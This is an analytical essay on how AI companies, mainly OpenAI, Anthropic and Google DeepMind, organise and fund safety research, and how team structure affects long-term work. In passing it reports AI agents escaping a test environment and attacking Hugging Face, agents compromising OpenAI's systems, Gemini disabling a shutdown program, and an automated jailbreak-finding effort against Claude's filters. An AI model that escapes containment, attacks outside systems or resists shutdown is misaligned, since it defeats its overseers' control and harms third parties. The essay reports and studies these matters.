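OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The amount was a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. It could spread that amount over the four years in very different ways. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that nobody told the team which of these OpenAI meant:

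| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |
| A fifth every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Using a fifth every year would take four times as much in total as either of the other schedules, and it fits the wording least well.

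Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary share of the company's computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

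OODA Loop said that a member of the team gave a similar account in a separate report, and that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power. Two years later, an investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not support the team as its announcement had led people to expect. A team cannot plan large experiments around computing power that may arrive in three years, and Kahn reports that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The people who refused the team's requests could also have told it when to expect more. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the exact wording of the announcement, because a share of 1–2% in the first year would be consistent with a plan to provide most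 of the computing power at the end.

OpenAI also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count work done elsewhere in the company, and the four years do not end until July 2027. Keeping the promise probably now requires a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and now uses 1,000 units a year, it could supply the full 20 units with 2% of this year's use. No public accounts show whether it has supplied the promised amount.

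### Why Leike left and what replaced the team

Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and stopped working at the company, although he did not formally resign until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said Superalignment's shortage of computing power grew worse after the dispute, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts may be right, since an existing shortage could have worsened.

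Leike resigned two days after Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a "breaking point". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. The work became part of its broader research, according to Goldman (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by describing an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop". A year and a half later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a similar reason for changing course, so the preference can be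 sincere. OpenAI had still dropped a four-year programme less than a quarter of the way through and replaced it with shorter work.

Many researchers left during the same period. The Decoder reported that at least seven people working on AGI safety had left since November 2023, including two whom OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks. By August 2024, about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). John Schulman, a co-founder who had led alignment after Leike, followed him to Anthropic. Before Murati also left, she often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team.

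The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, suspected that others had left because they shared his view that the company was close to AGI and not ready for it. In an interview with Fortune (2024), he also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI's risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Kokotajlo had already lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders when he said this, but the number of departures is hard to explain as the result of a routine reorganisation.

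### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised OpenAI on the company's and the world's ability to handle increasingly powerful AI. Brundage wanted to work independently and have more freedom to publish. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, and the remaining members joined other teams.

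A month earlier, Altman had announced Mission Alignment, a team led by Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments in February 2026.

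Neither closure is good evidence about technical research. AGI Readiness mainly gave advice, and a seven-person group promoting a mission could do little foundational work. Lists of OpenAI's "disbanded safety teams" often include both alongside Superalignment, which makes the record look more uniform than it is. The closures matter more for the loss of people whose job was to raise questions that no product team had asked.

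### The merger of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice-president of research and safety. In a memo to staff, chief research officer Mark Chen presented the change as a way to integrate safety more closely with research. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

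Heidecke's responsibilities had included alignment, assessments of dangerous abilities and a method of training models with written rules. This was largely applied work on current models and was already close to product development, so the merger differed in kind from the closure of Superalignment. Stan notes that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

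Other executives left at about the same time, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. They included the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Commercial managers left too, so the July changes were part of a wider reorganisation.

### Whether Preparedness still exists

In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

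OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) points out that the two accounts agree about the division of responsibility and that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet had published the first version of its own story without asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have asked.

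The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a team. A dedicated team has its own leader, staff and budget. Dylan Scandinaro had led Preparedness only since February, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). If the team's leads now sit in other teams and have no common leader below Jain, Preparedness is no longer a dedicated team by that definition, even if every member still does the same work. If the leads share a budget and produce one assessment of each model, OpenAI can fairly argue that the team continues.

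The Hugging Face attack combined hacking ability, a willingness to break rules and a failure of containment. Specialists in separate teams could each judge the risk in their own area acceptable and miss the danger of the combination. Jain may be able to prevent that if she has enough time and authority to review the whole assessment. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing who signs off on these assessments and how many people work on them.

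### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

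OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not publish the details, or link the dismissals to METR or to the attack.

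The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups:

- Korbak says that a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. In the letter, he says he followed company policies while they were still being written.
- Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruitment. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, and that it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

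Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's Astra models are to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the leak damaged their efforts to agree with other companies on limits for such models.

Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they shared information with outsiders as part of their work, so the disagreement may be more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. OpenAI may also have evidence of more serious violations that it can't or won't disclose. Without that evidence, nobody outside the company can judge whether the dismissals were fair.

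In an earlier case of this kind, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. Balesni's account is similar. Safety researchers probably face this problem more often than most employees, because their work requires them to talk to outsiders about the company's most sensitive models.

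Whoever is right, the dismissals interrupted work that depended on personal trust. Korbak had built a relationship with METR during a difficult investigation, and Balesni was negotiating across several companies. A successor can't take over either role just by reading their files. The researchers also fear that colleagues will stop raising concerns. They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help even if the company's account is accurate.

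### Goodfire's researchers inside OpenAI

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire, which had announced that it would place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, has a different role from the others. Its researchers will examine models' internal activity to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

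Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. That seems right, and it may not be a bad thing. OpenAI gets interpretability specialists without building a larger team, and Goodfire can test its methods on some of the most capable models. But a contractor that reports mainly to its client is poorly placed to act as an independent check.

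OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its valuation in February. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the talks took place as OpenAI staff tried to understand how their AI had caused the summer's security breaches. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could become more valuable on its own. In 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get enough computing power for its plans, but two years later, when the company had an urgent use for interpretability, it was willing to discuss paying billions for it.

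The other assessments are more independent but short:

| Partner | What it will assess | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | In phases |

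Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Critics say this is far less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four partners seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and it expects to deepen the relationships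 over time.

### Does long-term work lose to products?

One explanation for this history is that OpenAI favours products over long-term safety work whenever the two compete. OpenAI's leaders offer another, that safety researchers have more influence when they work alongside the people building models. Separate safety teams would disappear under either explanation, so the number of closures isn't evidence for one over the other.

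Superalignment is the best evidence for the first explanation. It had a public promise, a co-founder as its leader and a task the company called critical, yet it could not get the computing power it asked for. Preparedness had trouble too, in its case with deadlines. According to *The Washington Post*, OpenAI compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 into about a week. But the explanation's "whenever" is too strong, because OpenAI kept Gao's interpretability research and helped pay for the UK's Alignment Project, neither of which was likely to improve a product soon.

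The best evidence for the second explanation comes from the weeks after the July merger, when OpenAI paused some training and gave safety and security most of the computing power for its Astra experiments. Superalignment never had that kind of priority. It is hard to give the merger much credit, though, because OpenAI had just discovered that its agents had compromised the company's own systems. A separate safety team might have won the same resources in an emergency, and the company's leaders might have acted with neither a merged team nor a separate one.

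Both explanations may be true, but of different kinds of work. People who test a model before release benefit from sitting next to its developers, who can fix a fault the same day. Theoretical research on models that don't exist yet is no use to those developers this quarter, and it needs a budget they can't take. Integration could therefore strengthen applied safety work while leaving foundational research with nobody to defend it.

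Better data could test this:

| Evidence | If long-term work loses to products | If integration gives safety influence | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fewer people do foundational work after each merger | Safety staff grow and take part in decisions about models | Occasional counts of single teams |
| Computing power | Managers refuse long-term projects when power is scarce | Safety gets enough power without an emergency | Figures for a few weeks in summer 2026, and nothing official on the 20% promise |
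| Publications | Fewer papers on problems without a current use | More papers on models still in training | Whatever OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Delayed releases | Delays follow accidents | Delays also follow early warnings | Announced delays, but seldom the arguments behind them |

Publications are the easiest evidence to study, since anyone can sort OpenAI's papers by purpose and compare the years before and after a reorganisation. They are also the easiest to misread, because a paper may appear long after the team behind it has closed, as the one on GPT-4's features did, and the company may decide not to publish unwelcome results. Staff numbers can mislead too, because OpenAI could move 25 people to other teams without dismissing any of them and still end the programme they worked on.

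The most useful evidence of OpenAI's priorities would be how it allocates computing power, because AI developers never have enough of it. Each quarter, OpenAI could publish the share that goes to foundational safety research and the share of requests for computing power that it refuses, without revealing anything about its models. The four-year deadline it set itself in 2023 is next July, which would be a natural time to report how much of the promised 20% it has used.

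## How other AI companies organise safety research, and what the structure changes

OpenAI has moved most of its safety researchers into teams that build or release models. Anthropic has kept separate safety groups and publishes target dates for some of their work. Google DeepMind does some of both, and this year Google moved one of the safety teams out of DeepMind. These arrangements affect who can take a researcher off a five-year project when something urgent comes up.

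### Anthropic's separate groups

Anthropic has separate groups for alignment, interpretability and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The interpretability team dates from the company's founding in 2021. Jan Leike joined Anthropic to work on alignment after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The Frontier Red Team tests whether models could help with dangerous tasks such as hacking or making biological weapons. Sam Bowman, who led one of the company's technical safety groups, wrote in September 2024 that the group had a "pretty broad and long-term mandate".

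Anthropic's interpretability team pursued full reverse-engineering for nearly six years before it changed its priorities this month, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. The separate structure may explain part of the difference. But the interpretability team also had Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, whereas Superalignment lost Ilya Sutskever's influence within five months of its launch. A team may last because of one well-placed person, which outsiders can't see from an organisation chart.

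### Goals with dates

A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, took effect on 24 February. It includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes the dates will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments with different managers to cooperate. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version but shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that can elect most of the board.

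Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the earlier ones, including these six:

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no dated goal to follow it |
| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
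| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Finished |
| Train and audit Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal went best and was the easiest to score. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to get past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It tested an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of the filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic scored the results itself, but it had published the test eight months earlier.

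The alignment goal had no such test. Anthropic had promised to check its training data against Claude's constitution, use interpretability to learn what ordinary tests would miss, and thoroughly challenge its own arguments that its models were safe. It now includes interpretability evidence in its reports on new models. It stopped routinely checking the training data because a trial had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. But it admits that it challenged its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended.

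Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date and said it would think about which alignment goals are most effective. Alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal, apart from a promise to keep the public constitution up to date. The timing is awkward because Anthropic thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

The delay to the secure research environment is more relevant to long programmes. In May, Anthropic moved people and money from this ambitious project to a broad set of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good in the next few months. That decision may well have been right. No product team was involved, so a long project can lose staff to urgent safety work as easily as to product work.

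The roadmap does little to protect foundational research. Its latest target date is 1 July 2027, and none of its current goals is about understanding how networks work. It could draw people away from that research, since a manager who has to staff a public goal due in January and a theory due in 2031 will probably staff the public goal first.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the danger, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

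In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports three charges that CAIS makes against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement's signatories include people who want AI development to stop and others who want it to go as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic's branding is misleading, but would probably disagree about what the company should do instead. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has also advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

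Anthropic does not seem to have replied directly. At the stock exchange the next day, Dario Amodei said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). In September, after a researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

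The charge about pausing is the most relevant to how companies organise research. Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and it did. It has since delayed training its latest model, so dropping the commitment did not mean that it would never slow down. But a researcher who relies on a company's promise for five years takes the risk that the company will change its mind.

### Google DeepMind's research groups

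In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described a group that had grown 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. It included Neel Nanda's interpretability team, researchers studying how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. The group belonged to a larger safety organisation under Dragan, which also trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. The long-term researchers therefore had their own leaders but were still close to the people working on Google's products.

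This arrangement fits how the interpretability team has worked. The team itself decided to change direction in 2025, published its reasons and left some room for curiosity-driven research. It could also examine Gemini directly, as it did when the model disabled a shutdown program.

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that houses these groups, changed leadership this year. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, moved from chief executive to chairman in August, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge while remaining Google's chief AI architect. Hassabis expressed confidence in him in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. The person who settles disputes over staff and money for alignment research now also has duties across the rest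 of Google, though none of this shows that the research has lost either.

### Google's responsibility team

Later in August, Google announced that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team is separate from Shah's alignment researchers and Nanda's interpretability team. It tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. An anonymous news summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, adds that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing power and that other safety teams will stay at DeepMind.

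Members of DeepMind's AI responsibility team told managers that the move to global affairs would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) gives both sides, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report based on an internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared they would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, and says the move was expected in early September.

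Google had used a similar argument for a move in the opposite direction. In April 2024, it brought Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). The two moves may not have involved the same people, but Google valued closeness to the models in 2024 and closeness to other responsibility teams in 2026, and a team can't be as close as it wants to both.

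*Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes an earlier case, in which Google divided a responsible-innovation team of about 30 people and moved 90% of them to trust and safety, which was also part of global affairs. In both cases, the staff kept their jobs and senior managers decided where they would work.

The staff's concern about independence seems reasonable. A test showing that Gemini could help make a weapon would be an argument for stricter regulation, and the same department would oversee both the testers and Google's lobbyists. This conflict might not affect the tests. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also belonged to its policy division in 2025, partly so that it could tell the public and governments what it found. The important questions are whether Google's testers can publish unwelcome results and examine a model before release. Google has not said enough about either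 for outsiders to judge.

### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

**Meta** closed its Responsible Innovation team in 2022. In 2023, it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. In 2025, it gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and cut about 600 jobs there, some of them in FAIR, its long-term research laboratory. The new organisation has a director of alignment, but Meta has published little about any long-term programme. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who find catastrophic risks. It recommends that Meta have the framework audited, and criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

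**Microsoft** had about 30 people in its Ethics and Society team in 2020. It cut the team to about seven in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, according to Platformer. It kept a red team and an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules, and placed many other specialists in product groups. In November 2025, it founded a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who promised AI that would remain under human control. That team's job is to build models, so at the start of 2026 Microsoft had many people doing applied safety work but no prominent programme of long-term alignment research.

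**xAI**, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, never built a large public alignment group. It published a draft risk policy in February 2025, missed its May deadline for a final version and released one in August. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. That month, a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. One former employee's opinion is weak evidence, but xAI has published little research that contradicts it.

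**Safe Superintelligence** is the company Sutskever started in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, so it has no separate safety team. It planned to sell nothing before reaching that goal, which in principle removes the conflict between research and products. Investors gave it $3 billion in its first year. One of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025, and by the end of that year the company had published almost nothing that outsiders could use to judge its progress on safety.

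### How the three structures work

These companies combine, in different proportions, dedicated safety teams, safety researchers embedded in the teams that build models, and research done outside the company at a university, nonprofit or specialist business.

| | Dedicated team | Embedded staff | Outside organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | The team's leader, within limits set by executives | The head of the model or product team | Its own leaders and its funders |
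| Who can move people to urgent work | Senior executives | Their immediate manager | Nobody at the AI company |
| Access to models | Usually good, but computing power may be short | Best, including models still in training | Public models, or whatever a contract allows |
| How it usually fails | Executives withhold resources or close it, or others ignore its results | Short tasks gradually replace the research | Money runs out, staff leave or access ends |

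**Dedicated teams.** Studies of ordinary corporate research give some support to keeping researchers apart from product divisions. In *R&D, Organization Structure, and the Development of Corporate Technological Knowledge* (2004), Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman compared large American companies that centralised their research with others that left it to their divisions. Inventions from the centralised companies had a larger and broader influence on later patents. However, companies that want broad research may be more likely to centralise it, so the structure may not have caused the whole difference.

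A separate budget protects a team only if the managers who want the money can't take it. Superalignment lacked that protection, because the executives who refused its requests for computing power were also responsible for products. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* found a related problem at NASA, where the shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight while under pressure to keep to a schedule. The board recommended an independent engineering authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

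Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had better-protected funding than any AI safety team, because AT&T was a regulated monopoly and could pass the cost of research on to telephone customers. After the government broke up the monopoly in 1984, support for basic science shrank, and a later owner ended the laboratory's basic physics research in 2008. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that scientists at large American companies in a range of industries published less research between 1980 and 2006, and that investors came to value such research less. Even a generous company may stop paying for research when competition increases, and AI developers already face far more competition than AT&T did.

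Distance from products can also make research less useful. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto had a working personal computer with a mouse and windows in 1973, but Xerox didn't sell one until 1981, and other companies made most of the money. An alignment team could develop a good method and find that nobody training the next model has time to try it. Anthropic's interpretability team has largely avoided this problem by helping with audits before each release, though that work takes time from its longer projects.

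**Embedded staff.** Researchers in a model-building team can get faults fixed quickly, but they also share their colleagues' deadlines. If urgent work takes up one month in every three, a programme with four years of sequential steps will take six, and hiring more people won't help if the manager calls them away too. Repeated delays can leave the programme with no results, even if no executive decides to end it.

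Boeing's experience suggests that embedding safety staff in a product team may not give them the power to overrule it. Some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, which a congressional committee later made public, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the committee criticised this arrangement among other failures. The survey doesn't show how much the pressure contributed to the crashes, and approving a design is very different from developing a theory.

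**Outside organisations.** No AI company can order an outside researcher to work on its next release. MIRI worked on a theory of agency for about a decade without a product, which few companies would have tolerated. Its example also shows that freedom from product work doesn't guarantee useful results.

Long-term funding seems to help good scientists take risks. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute funds people for at least five years, tolerates early failure and usually gives them time to wind down if it ends their support. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants, who had shorter funding cycles and more tightly defined projects. They also produced more papers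 that attracted little attention, which is consistent with taking bigger risks. The institute picks its scientists for their promise and pays them generously, so the length of the funding may explain only part of the difference.

The main weakness of outside research is limited access to companies' models. A mathematician studying agency can work without it, and many interpretability researchers can use models with downloadable weights. But someone studying how alignment training changes the most capable models needs a company's permission. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, as OpenAI has begun to do. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access. Evaluations lasting weeks or months won't meet the needs of a five-year programme, though a longer agreement of the same kind might.

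### Which structure best shelters a five-year programme

An outside organisation that already holds five years of funding protects long-term safety research best. An AI company can cut off the organisation's access to models, but it can't reassign the organisation's staff or spend the organisation's budget on something else.

Few outside groups have that much money in hand. The table assumes, as before, that each grant renewal has an 80% chance of success. It gives the yearly risk of closure or redirection at which a company's team would be as likely as an outside group to last five years.

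| Outside group's funding | Chance it lasts five years | Equivalent yearly risk for a company team |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grants | 41% | 16% |
| Two-year grants | 64% | 9% |
| Three-year grants | 80% | 4% |
| Five years' money in advance | Close to 100% | Close to 0% |

Long-term research would therefore be safer in a company team with a 10% yearly risk of closure than in a nonprofit funded by one-year grants, but less safe than in a nonprofit with two-year grants. Nobody knows the real risk for any of these teams. Anthropic's interpretability team would suggest a low figure and OpenAI's Superalignment team a very high one, and there are too few others to say which is typical.

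The case against relying on embedded staff is stronger than the case for ranking outside organisations above dedicated teams. The mechanism is simple, research on centralised laboratories supports it, and urgent work has displaced longer projects even at Anthropic, where safety has unusually strong support. The ranking is more tentative because it rests mainly on who controls the money, with some support from research in biology. At a particular company, a founder like Olah could make a dedicated team the better choice.

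The ranking also depends on the type of research. For theory, an outside group that already has its funding is the better choice. For interpretability on the most capable models, a dedicated team inside a company is probably still better, because five years of secure funding is little use to researchers who can't study those models. A company could combine the advantages by giving an outside group all five years' funding at the start and a contract guaranteeing access to its models for the same period.
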